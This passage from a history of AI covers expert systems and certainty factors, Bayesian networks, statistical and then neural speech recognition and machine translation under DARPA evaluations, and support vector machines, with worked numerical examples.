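MYCIN had more influence as a model for other programs. Its developers separated the general machinery from the medical rules and distributed that machinery as EMYCIN, so that others could add rules for their own subjects. Wyatt credits EMYCIN with encouraging widespread experiments in universities and companies in the early 1980s.

The best-known commercial system was XCON, originally called R1, at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered DEC's VAX computers from a catalogue of hundreds of components, and some orders left out essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. Technical editors had to check each order by hand. DEC had tried and failed to automate the job with conventional programs before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a rule-based one. He and his associates delivered it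 in 1980 with about 750 rules. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

LISP, the language of symbolic AI, ran slowly on ordinary computers, so two companies that grew out of MIT's AI laboratory, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold computers designed to run it. These often cost more than $50,000 each. A laboratory that had bought them and trained its staff on them had a strong reason to keep choosing projects that used them.

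In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build parallel computers for logical reasoning. The ministry spent more than 50 billion yen on it. In the United States, DARPA, which had long funded symbolic AI, responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put its cost at about $1 billion over ten years. Much of this went to chips and parallel computers, but the plan also relied on expert systems for military uses such as an assistant for fighter pilots. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, recalls that the popular press began covering the subject around 1982 and that some American corporations became interested in building their own systems.

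### Why AI researchers avoided probability

Statisticians already had a rule for combining uncertain evidence. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of a disease before a test by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it. If the odds are 1 to 4 and a result is twice as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, the odds become 2 to 4.

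Calculating the probability of a disease became difficult when there were many findings. Twenty findings, each present or absent, have more than a million combinations, and a complete table would need a probability for every combination in every disease. Researchers could reduce the table to 20 numbers per disease by assuming that the findings were independent within each disease. They usually also assumed that each patient had exactly one of the diseases. Critics called this method "idiot Bayes", because doctors knew that both assumptions were often false. Even with these simplifications, the method required more estimates than most realistic applications could supply, as Adams (1976) noted in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. Some leading researchers had already abandoned the older probabilistic methods by then. *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*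 dates Gorry's rejection of them to the early 1970s.

The simplified method still worked well on some problems. In 1972 F. T. de Dombal's group in Leeds reported on 304 patients with acute abdominal pain. Their Bayesian program made the right diagnosis in 91.8 percent of cases, compared with 79.6 percent for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. The task was narrow, and the group had collected good data for it, which MYCIN's developers did not have for theirs.

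The Stanford team had at first intended to use probabilities too. In January 1976 Edward Shortliffe, who had created MYCIN as a doctoral student, argued in an internal memo that the team should carefully consider a model in which experts would also estimate the probability of each conclusion before seeing any evidence. The team never implemented it, partly for lack of time but mainly because the program was already making good decisions. Some members also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule instead of two or more.

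Some expert systems still used probability. At about the same time, SRI built PROSPECTOR, a program for mineral exploration, around a modified form of Bayes' theorem. Statisticians and decision analysts also went on using probability, and had their own funding and journals. Expert systems therefore kept probability out of much of AI but did not crowd it out of research as a whole.

### The assumptions hidden in certainty factors

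Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan had presented certainty factors as an alternative to probability theory. Adams showed that much of their model was equivalent to probability theory with unstated assumptions of independence, and that it could rank conclusions in the wrong order. The original definition of a certainty factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9, it removes 0.1 of the remaining 0.2, which gives a factor of 0.5. If the same evidence raises the probability of another disease from 0.2 to 0.8, it removes 0.6 of the remaining 0.8, which gives that disease a higher factor, 0.75, even though it is still less probable than the first.

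In 1986 David Heckerman found a more consistent interpretation, which he sets out in *The Certainty-Factor Model*. A positive certainty factor equals (*λ* − 1)/*λ*, where *λ* is a likelihood ratio. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore correspond to ratios of 2.5 and 2. Bayes' theorem requires multiplying the ratios when the evidence is independent. The product is 5, which converts back to a factor of (5 − 1)/5, or 0.8, the same answer MYCIN's formula had given.

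Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. With more than two possible conclusions, this is a stronger assumption than the one in idiot Bayes. Heckerman gives the example of identifying an aircraft from its speed and size. The two might be independent within each type. But "not a fighter" covers airliners, light aircraft and everything else, and in that mixture a large aircraft is more likely to be fast.

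For example, if radio, television and a newspaper each report that thousands of people have died, and each report has a certainty factor of 0.6, the combined factor is 0.936, even if all three copied the same source.

In a second example, two neighbours telephone Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. The calls make an alarm more likely, and an alarm makes a burglary more likely. Holmes then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. In a system of separate rules, the earthquake strengthens the belief in an alarm, which in turn strengthens the belief in a burglary. A sensible person would instead think a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary does not help, since without the telephone calls the news should not change the belief in a burglary. To get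 every case right, the system would need a separate rule for every combination of observations.

These faults had little effect on MYCIN's recommendations. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper, of the Stanford group, reran the ten meningitis cases after rounding every certainty factor to coarser scales. The recommended treatment changed in one case when the only values were 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and in three when they were 0, 1/2 and 1. Most chains of reasoning were short, and one antibiotic often covers several organisms, so errors in the numbers rarely changed the prescription. MYCIN's good scores in 1979 were therefore weak evidence that certainty factors would work elsewhere.

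### Pearl's answer

In the 1980s Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks, which he presented in full in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point stands for an uncertain fact and arrows show direct influences, usually from causes to effects. An expert supplies the probability of each fact given every combination of the facts with arrows leading to it. A missing arrow makes an assumption of independence explicit, so other people can question it.

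This answered the practical objection. Holmes's problem has six facts: a burglary, an earthquake, the alarm, the newscast and the two calls. A complete table of their combinations needs 63 separate probabilities, but the network needs only 12, because each call depends only on the alarm, the newscast depends only on the earthquake, and the alarm depends only on the burglary and the earthquake. Experts also find it easier to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly a symptom points to a disease, and the network lets them estimate in whichever direction they prefer.

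With the 12 probabilities that Heckerman supplies, the calculation gives these results:

| What Holmes knows | Probability that the alarm rang | Probability of a burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 0.01% |
| Both neighbours called | 17% | 0.16% |
| Both called, and the radio reported an earthquake | 73% | 0.06% |

The newscast makes the alarm more likely and the burglary less likely, and separate rules could not produce both effects. If nobody had called, the newscast would have left the probability of a burglary at 0.01 percent. Shortliffe later accepted much of the criticism. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe conclude that the networks, which they call belief networks, overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

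### The end of the boom

Meanwhile, companies were learning how much work it took to write and maintain rules. Specialists called knowledge engineers had to interview experts and turn their answers into rules, which could take years. After XCON was delivered, DEC's engineers needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it. By then it had about 1,000 rules. It later grew to 2,500, and the company set up a training programme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

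Large rule sets were also brittle, meaning that small changes or unfamiliar cases could produce bad mistakes. According to *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, rules that made sense on their own often gave unexpected results alongside many others. In 1976, Jan Aikins, a member of the MYCIN group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the program worse. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) wrote in *Expert Systems* that these programs relied more on ready-made tactics than on first principles, and that their rules often did not specify the limits of the knowledge they contained. An expert system could therefore apply its rules to a case that a human specialist might recognize as outside their field.

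The market for LISP machines failed first. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run LISP well enough at a much lower price. That year Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt, and Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and cut its spending on AI. The Fifth Generation project produced working parallel computers but had little commercial effect before it ended in 1992. The Strategic Computing Initiative ended in 1993.

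In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh traces the decline. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, dropped sharply and reached its lowest point in about 1999. Attendance measures interest, not research output, and in the boom years many attendees probably had something to sell. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which reduced the openings for doctoral students and young researchers.

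AI also became more varied. Two general conferences had dominated the field in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s attendance had recovered and was spread over about a dozen more specialised ones. Rodney Brooks at MIT built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings instead of planning from an internal model. Other researchers worked on genetic algorithms, which improve a set of candidate solutions by recombining the best of them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, published in 1995, covered many approaches and gave particular attention to probability. Expert systems had disappointed the people paying for them rather than losing to a single rival, and this left room for several alternatives at once.

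Rule-based software survived. Some groups within companies continued under other names, and in the 1990s the software industry sold the same basic idea as "business logic". Rules also became central to network security. The losses fell mainly on companies and research groups that had promised to do much more than automate a well-understood procedure.

The harm done by neglecting probability is harder to judge. Twelve years passed between Adams's criticism and Pearl's book, and slow computers alone do not explain the delay. The geneticist Sewall Wright had drawn diagrams similar to Pearl's in 1921, and the statistician I. J. Good had described a version in 1961. But in the early 1970s nobody had a practical method for calculating with large networks, so the decision to avoid probability was reasonable. By 1976 MYCIN's developers knew of a better-founded model, but they kept the old one because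 it worked well enough for their purpose.

Returning to probability earlier would probably not have saved the expert systems industry, since experts would still have had to draw the networks and keep them up to date. But it could have drawn attention sooner to another advantage of probabilities, that a computer can estimate them by counting examples. A group at IBM was already doing this with speech in the 1970s, but did not call its work AI.

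## Statistical models in speech recognition and translation, 1975 to 2016

In 1972 IBM set up a research group to make computers transcribe continuous speech. Frederick Jelinek, who took charge of it that summer, came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through noisy channels. His group estimated probabilities from recordings and text, while most other American researchers wrote rules based on linguistics. By the 1990s IBM's methods dominated speech recognition and were spreading to translation. Researchers tried neural networks on both problems in that decade, but neural networks replaced large parts of IBM's methods only between 2011 and 2016.

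### IBM's break with linguistic rules

IBM had a commercial motive for working on speech recognition. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that the company feared customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition was expected to need much more. ARPA had started its own speech project in 1971, and most of its teams compared recordings with stored patterns and wrote rules by hand. The exception was Dragon, a statistical system built by Jim and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon. Jelinek, who later hired both of them, considered it clearly the best of the ARPA systems.

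Statistical work on language had a poor reputation at the time. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order had probably never occurred in English. He argued that any statistical model would therefore reject both equally, although only the first is grammatical. The argument fails because a model can give different probabilities to two sentences that are absent from its training data, but it was persuasive. Liberman's obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010) quotes an AI professor's advice to students in the 1970s: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

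John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, had also discouraged funders. He chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the US government to stop funding machine translation. In a 1969 letter he compared speech researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" and implied that they should wait for better science. Most American companies then stayed out of the field or worked on small tasks, such as recognising isolated words from one speaker. IBM could continue because it paid for its own research.

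IBM lent Jelinek's group three linguists. When the group moved from artificial sentences to real ones in about 1978, it needed a description of English, and one of the linguists, Stan Petrick, promised to "just make a little grammar". He never produced one, and the three linguists returned to their old department. The group counted sequences of three words instead. Jelinek became notorious for a remark that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist, but he kept looking for a better grammar. In 1987 he commissioned the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of English sentences so that a program could learn from them.

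Counting words required machine-readable text, which was scarce. The historian Xiaochang Li describes IBM's unusual supply in *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future* (Issues in Science and Technology). During a federal antitrust case from 1969 to 1982, IBM had keypunch operators type out witness testimony, and its speech group used the transcripts, about 100 million words, as training text. Few university groups could have copied the method at that scale.

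### How a hidden Markov model scores a sentence

IBM's recogniser looked for the sentence *W* that was most probable given the sound *A*. By Bayes' theorem, this is the sentence with the largest value of

P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*).

The acoustic model gives the first factor, the probability of the sound if the speaker said *W*. The language model gives the second, the probability that the speaker would say *W*.

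The acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, which treats each word as a chain of states, roughly one or more for each sound in it. The states are hidden because the recogniser has only the recording and must infer which state produced each part of it. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Cut the recording into hundredths of a second and label each slice with the nearest of 200 standard sounds.
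2. Join the chains for the words of a candidate sentence into one long chain.
3. For each state, look up how likely it is to produce each sound, and how likely the speaker is to stay there or move to the next state. The program has already learned these numbers from recordings of known sentences.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each possible path through the chain.

Suppose a word has two states and its recording has three slices, labelled x, x and y. The first state produces x with probability 0.8. The second produces x with probability 0.3 and y with 0.7. Staying in the first state and moving on are equally likely, and the speaker must start in the first state and finish in the second. If the speaker stays in the first state for two slices, the probability is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.112. If the speaker moves on after one, it is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.042. The two add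 up to 0.154, but IBM used a faster search that follows only the most likely path, which here gives 0.112.

For the language model, the group estimated the probability of each word from the two before it. With a plain count, any three-word sequence missing from the training text would get a probability of zero. IBM therefore used a weighted average of three frequencies: how often the word follows the previous two words, how often it follows the previous word, and how often it occurs overall. Suppose "today" never follows "ship sails" in the text, follows "sails" 2 percent of the time, and makes up 0.1 percent of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its probability after "ship sails" is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061.

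The language model can outweigh the acoustic model. If a recording has probability 0.002 given the sentence "the sheep sails today" and 0.001 given "the ship sails today", the sound alone favours "sheep". But if the language model gives the two sentences probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.0001, the products are 1 in 50 million for "sheep" and 1 in 10 million for "ship", so the recogniser chooses "ship" without anyone having to write a rule about what sails.

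### DARPA's shared tasks

In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA and adopted IBM's practice of comparing algorithms on fixed data. He extended it into a shared-task evaluation, in which a funder sets one task, one dataset and one hidden test for all competing teams. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that did not compete, ran the tests.

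The usual measure was the word error rate. A scorer lines up the program's output with a correct transcript, counts the wrong, missing and extra words, and divides the total by the number of words in the transcript. If someone says "show all the ships in port" and the program prints "show all ships in the port", it has missed one word and added one, so the rate is two errors in six words, or 33 percent. Because extra words count, a very bad recogniser can score above 100 percent.

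DARPA wanted the tests mainly to win back trust. Pierce's accusations were still influential, and Wayne had to convince sceptics that the money would buy measurable results. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) write that no other sort of programme could have got funding at the time, at least in America. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) report that some officials were still unconvinced and that researchers complained it felt like being back in first grade. But laboratories soon began testing their own systems every hour on data they had set aside, and some joined the evaluations without DARPA money.

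The scores let an official who knew nothing about acoustics see whether a project was advancing. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* charts error rates from 1988 to 2003 on tasks ranging from read sentences with a 1,000-word vocabulary to news broadcasts and telephone conversations. Liberman credits this record of gradual progress with sustaining funding for decades before the field had a hugely successful product. The shared data also made it easier for new teams to join. Still, Lippmann (1997) found in *Speech recognition by machines and humans* that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clearly recorded read speech.

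The evaluations also helped statistical methods spread to other work on language. Bob Moore, a specialist in formal grammars, recalls in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that when he first heard Jelinek speak, in 1984, he was sure the approach could not be useful. He changed his mind gradually, after meeting Jelinek often at DARPA events from about 1989. According to Green's (2026) review of *Divination Engines*, Li argues that the main advantage of statistical systems was how well they suited the tests, more than how well they worked. This is plausible, since teams could retrain a statistical system on each new dataset but had to revise hand-written rules themselves. But researchers had already tried hand-written rules in the ARPA project of the 1970s.

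*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing about how the field had changed. Senior members remembered "patient money" from DARPA, with no required results. One of them dated the change to 2001, when Anthony Tether became the agency's director and demanded metrics every year. Some said this demand was why ideas that did not score well immediately, including neural networks until 2011, lacked funding. Others said benchmarks had helped people exchange ideas and abandon elegant techniques that didn't work. The interviews are good evidence of how researchers experienced the system, but they took place long after the events, and everyone interviewed had stayed in the field.

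### The argument for higher error rates

In the mid-1990s three speech researchers objected that the tests were holding the field back. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, gave the argument at length, and Bourlard had presented it at a conference the year before. It runs as follows:

1. A leading recogniser has many parts, and researchers have spent years adjusting them to work together.
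2. The system has therefore settled in a local minimum, where almost any small change raises the error rate.
3. A new idea replaces one part while the others still suit the old one. The error rate will almost certainly rise at first, even if the idea is good.
4. Researchers judge ideas by whether they lower the error rate, so they drop this one before anyone has adjusted the rest of the system to it.
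5. The field keeps making small improvements to the same design, although the hardest remaining problems probably need a different one.

*Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (Bourlard, 1995) concluded that researchers should sometimes accept a higher error rate for the sake of a better system later. It mentioned cases where this had worked, including one in which the error rate had first risen to 130 percent.

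To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose an established system has an error rate of 20 percent, which its many users lower by half a point a year. A new system starts at 24 percent, and a full team could lower its error rate by 1.5 points a year until it reached 15 percent. A third system also starts at 24 percent but can never get below 22.

| Year | Established system | Promising newcomer | Dead end |
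|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 1 | 19.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| 3 | 18.5% | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 22.0% |
| 5 | 17.5% | 16.5% | 22.0% |
| 6 | 17.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |

A funder who renews only the winner of each annual test would end the newcomer's grant in its first year. Even a three-year grant would run out before the newcomer caught up. But the newcomer and the dead end have identical scores until the second year, so the funder cannot use scores to tell them apart before then. Most new ideas that score badly are probably bad, and the 1996 argument gives no reliable way to pick out the exceptions.

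Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, restated the case and admitted that the original paper had focused largely on its authors' own proposals. They suspected that researchers were censoring themselves, and thought reviewers were not the main obstacle, because as reviewers and editors they had rarely received papers reporting worse results. They proposed judging an experiment by how important its question was and how well it was designed, which would at least let others learn why a new idea had failed.

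### Deep networks in speech recognition

Bourlard and Morgan had been working on one such new method since the late 1980s. In the standard recogniser of the time, each state of the hidden Markov model had a Gaussian mixture, a blend of bell-shaped curves that gave the probability of a sound in that state. They replaced the mixtures with a neural network that estimates the probability of each state given the sound. The recogniser divides this estimate by the state's overall frequency to get a score it can use. If the network gives 0.3 to a state that occurs 1 percent of the time and 0.4 to one that occurs 4 percent of the time, the scores are 30 and 10, so the rarer state fits the sound better.

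Such hybrids never disappeared, but they remained a minority method. *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, by Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, described one for DARPA's own test on news broadcasts, so the evaluations did not shut out neural networks altogether. Morgan, Zhu and colleagues (2005) observed in *Pushing the Envelope—Aside* that the field's basic way of measuring sound had hardly changed for decades.

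The change came in 2011, when Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu published *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. Their network had seven hidden layers instead of the usual one. On recorded telephone conversations from a collection called Switchboard, it cut the word error rate from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM compared results from several tasks in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*:

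| Task | Hours of training speech | Error with Gaussian mixtures | Error with a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Switchboard, second test | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

On the first Switchboard test, a system with Gaussian mixtures needed about 2,000 hours of speech to reach a word error rate of 18.6 percent. The gain from the deep network was much smaller on broadcast news, but the network had a lower error rate in every comparison.

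These newcomers did not have to start with a higher error rate. Seide and his colleagues kept the hidden Markov model, the pronunciation dictionary and the language model, so their network benefited from decades of work on those parts. The gain from the network was larger than any loss from a mismatch between it and the older parts. The shared benchmark then helped them, because other laboratories could see how much they stood to gain.

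### The two turns in machine translation

Jelinek's group had started work on translation in 1987, using nearly the same formula as for speech. To translate a French sentence *F*, the program looked for the English sentence *E* that maximized P(*F* | *E*) × P(*E*). It learned from the Canadian parliament's proceedings, which exist in both languages. In 1988 an anonymous reviewer for COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics, rejected the first results, commenting that "the crude force of computers is not science".

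Within about fifteen years, the statistical approach had become standard. The early IBM models translated word by word. Their successors, phrase-based systems, split a sentence into short sequences of words, looked up possible translations in a table built from existing translations, and used a language model to choose among them and put them in order. From 2007, Moses, a free software toolkit, gave researchers a complete phrase-based system. Gururaja and colleagues cite Moses as an early case of a whole research community converging on shared tools.

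In 1997 Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco published a neural alternative to statistical translation in *Recursive Hetero-Associative Memories for Translation*. One neural network turned a sentence into a list of numbers, and a second produced the translation from that list. Forcada and Ñeco tested the method only on very small tasks, and phrase-based systems led the field for most of the next two decades.

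In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google used a similar design in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, training it on about 12 million pairs of sentences. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human one. Their best single network scored 30.6 when translating English to French, below the 33.3 of an ordinary phrase-based system. Five networks together scored 34.8, but the best existing system scored 37.0.

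Neural translation was now in the position the 1996 paper had described, promising but still behind the leading method. But neural networks had already succeeded in speech and image recognition, which probably made researchers more patient. Improvements came quickly, including attention, which lets the second network draw on every word of the original sentence. At the annual translation evaluation in 2016, the University of Edinburgh's neural systems were best or tied for best in seven of the eight language directions they entered, among systems restricted to the supplied data. Google began replacing its phrase-based system with a neural one the same year. In its tests on several language pairs, human raters found about 60 percent fewer errors in the neural system's translations.

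### Evaluation, data and computing power

Rough calculations suggest that a lack of computing power held neural networks back more than the evaluations did. The 2011 speech network had about 45 million weights and was trained on 309 hours of speech, divided into 111 million slices of a hundredth of a second each. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each slice, so one pass through the data takes about 30 million billion operations. A good 1996 workstation, at perhaps 100 million operations a second, would have needed more than nine years for one pass, while a 2011 graphics chip, at 500 billion a second, needed about 17 hours.

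The gap in translation was far larger. Sutskever and his colleagues trained each of their large networks for about ten days on eight graphics chips. The same training would have taken a 1997 workstation roughly 2,000 years, so Forcada and Ñeco could not have won a translation contest with any amount of funding.

Data was less of an obstacle in both cases. Researchers had collected most of the Switchboard recordings in the early 1990s. By 1993, IBM had trained its French translation models on about 1.8 million pairs of sentences, roughly a seventh as many as Google's researchers used in 2014. But most other languages had far less translated text available.

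The evaluations may still have slowed the search for better training methods. Hinton and his colleagues blamed the weak results of the 1990s partly on the learning algorithms of the time, and a larger group of researchers might have improved those algorithms by working with small networks. Graphics chips became much easier to program for general use in 2007, four years before the Switchboard result, so any delay the evaluations caused to deep networks in speech after suitable hardware arrived was probably a few years at most.

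Linguists suffered a more lasting setback. They lost conference space to statistical methods and did not regain it when neural networks arrived. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, complain that it has become hard to publish computational linguistics at a computational linguistics conference. They describe a 2014 workshop in memory of the linguist Charles Fillmore, where they realised that many former attendees of the field's main meetings no longer felt welcome.

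## Support vector machines, 1992 to 2012

Neural networks had become popular after 1986, but most machine learning researchers lost interest in them again during the 1990s. Many moved to the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the widest gap between two classes, usually after a kernel implicitly maps the data to a new space. Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik published the method in 1992, after working together at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. Yann LeCun developed neural networks for reading handwriting at the same labs, and his website lists the SVM among the achievements of his former group and its predecessor, a department headed by Larry Jackel. In *Machine Learning's Arc Of History*, the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy describes Guyon, Vapnik and Boser as the main people behind SVMs and says Guyon got too little credit in the 1990s.

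### The widest gap

Suppose every example has a label of +1 or −1. A straight boundary between the two classes consists of the points where *w*·*x* + *b* = 0. Here *x* is the list of inputs, *w* is a list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The dot product *w*·*x* is the same weighted sum that a perceptron unit calculates. Many boundaries may separate the same examples, and an SVM uses the one with the widest empty strip around it, so that a new example can differ a little from the old ones and still fall on the right side.

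If *w* and *b* are scaled so that the nearest examples give +1 and −1, the strip is 2/‖*w*‖ wide, where ‖*w*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The widest strip therefore comes from the smallest weights that still separate the classes. For a negative example at (1, 1) and positive examples at (3, 3) and (5, 4), the best weights are both 0.5 and *b* is −2, which gives outputs of −1, 1 and 2.5. The strip is 2.83 wide, which is the distance between the first two points. These two points are the support vectors, and removing the third would not move the boundary.

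Real classes often overlap, so in 1995 Corinna Cortes and Vapnik published a "soft-margin" version that tolerates some errors. It minimises

½‖*w*‖² + *C* × (total slack).

An example with label *y* has a slack of 1 − *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*), or zero if that number is negative. Slack measures how far the example intrudes into the strip or beyond it. The user chooses *C*, the penalty on slack. Suppose a fourth example, at (2, 1), is positive but lies close to the negative one. The old boundary misclassifies it, with a slack of 1.5. A new boundary with weights 2 and 0 and *b* = −3 classifies all four examples correctly, but its strip is only 1 wide.

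| Boundary | ½‖*w*‖² | Total slack | Cost if *C* = 0.1 | Cost if *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide strip, one error | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 15.25 |
| Narrow strip, no errors | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A low *C* favours the wide strip and treats the odd example as noise, while a high *C* favours the boundary that fits every example.

### The kernel trick

A single perceptron unit could not learn exclusive-or because no straight boundary separates the cases where the two inputs differ from the cases where they match. But if each input is either −1 or +1, their product *x*₁*x*₂ is −1 when they differ and +1 when they match. With the product as a third input, a flat boundary separates the two cases.

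Adding products by hand soon becomes impractical. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and there are about 16 billion different products of up to four of them. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik avoided calculating these products. Training an SVM and using it both require only the dot products between pairs of examples, and a kernel is a formula that gives the dot product of two expanded examples directly from the original inputs. The quadratic kernel is

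*K*(*x*, *z*) = (1 + *x*·*z*)².

With two inputs, this expands to 1 + 2*x*₁*z*₁ + 2*x*₂*z*₂ + *x*₁²*z*₁² + *x*₂²*z*₂² + 2*x*₁*x*₂*z*₁*z*₂. The last term contains the product *x*₁*x*₂ for one example and *z*₁*z*₂ for the other, so the kernel includes the input needed to compute exclusive-or.

To classify a new example, the SVM multiplies its kernel value with each support vector by that vector's label and a learned coefficient, then adds up the results and *b*. For exclusive-or, all four examples are support vectors, each coefficient is 1/8 and *b* is 0. The input (1, −1) should give +1:

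| Support vector | Label | Kernel with (1, −1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | +1 | (1 + 2)² = 9 | 9/8 |
| (−1, 1) | +1 | (1 − 2)² = 1 | 1/8 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | (1 + 0)² = 1 | −1/8 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | (1 + 0)² = 1 | −1/8 |

The total is 1, as required. For any two inputs the sum simplifies to −*x*₁*x*₂. Another common kernel, the Gaussian, is 1 when two examples are identical and falls towards 0 as they grow less alike.

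Hinton (2012), in the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, called SVMs a clever reincarnation of perceptrons. Like an SVM, Rosenblatt's perceptron had a large layer of fixed features and one layer of adjustable weights. The kernel makes the fixed layer enormous with little extra computation, and the wide margin between classes reduces the risk of fitting noise, but an SVM still doesn't learn its features.

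### Why researchers preferred them

Training an SVM minimises a bowl-shaped function with a single lowest value, which any correct solver will reach. Two laboratories with the same data and settings therefore get the same classifier. Training a neural network starts from random weights and may produce a different classifier each time.

SVMs also came with guarantees about new data, one of which follows from the role of the support vectors. Suppose an SVM trained on 10,000 examples has 300 support vectors. Leaving out any of the other 9,700 examples and training again gives the same boundary, which classifies the missing example correctly. So if a researcher left out each example in turn, retrained the SVM and tested it on that example, it would make at most 300 errors, or 3 percent. Like most such results, this guarantee assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones.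 Nobody had comparably useful guarantees for large neural networks.

With a Gaussian kernel, the user of an SVM sets only *C* and the kernel's width, and can try a grid of values for both. Neural networks required choices about layers, units, starting weights and learning rates. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) says people thought training a neural network took "arcane black magic". Hinton agreed that SVMs needed less expertise, and recommended trying them on noisy data with fewer than about 100 inputs and a fairly simple structure. Many of the datasets available in the 1990s fit this description.

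### The contest over handwritten digits

The best-known comparison used images of handwritten digits. The rivals worked on it together, and *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995), an early version of the comparison, lists LeCun, Jackel, Guyon, Cortes and Vapnik among its eleven authors. The neural networks that did best were convolutional networks, which apply the same small, learned detectors at every position in an image.

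From 1998 the standard dataset was MNIST, with 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, collected results from many groups:

| Method | Year | Changes to the images | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | 1990s | None | 1.4% |
| SVM, polynomial kernel | 1998 | Slant removed | 1.1% |
| Convolutional network LeNet-5 | 1998 | None | 0.95% |
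| SVM, polynomial kernel | 1998 | Distorted copies added | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | Distorted copies added | 0.8% |
| Three convolutional networks combined | 1998 | Distorted copies added | 0.7% |
| SVM, polynomial kernel | 2002 | Slant removed, shifted copies added | 0.56% |
| Convolutional network | 2003 | Elastic distortions added | 0.4% |
| 35 convolutional networks combined | 2012 | Elastic distortions added | 0.23% |

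The best SVM of 1998 tied with LeNet-5 and made about ten more errors in 10,000 than the combined networks, a difference that could be due to chance. The tie was impressive because an SVM with an ordinary kernel has no information about which pixels are neighbours. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change its error rate, whereas a convolutional network depends on their arrangement.

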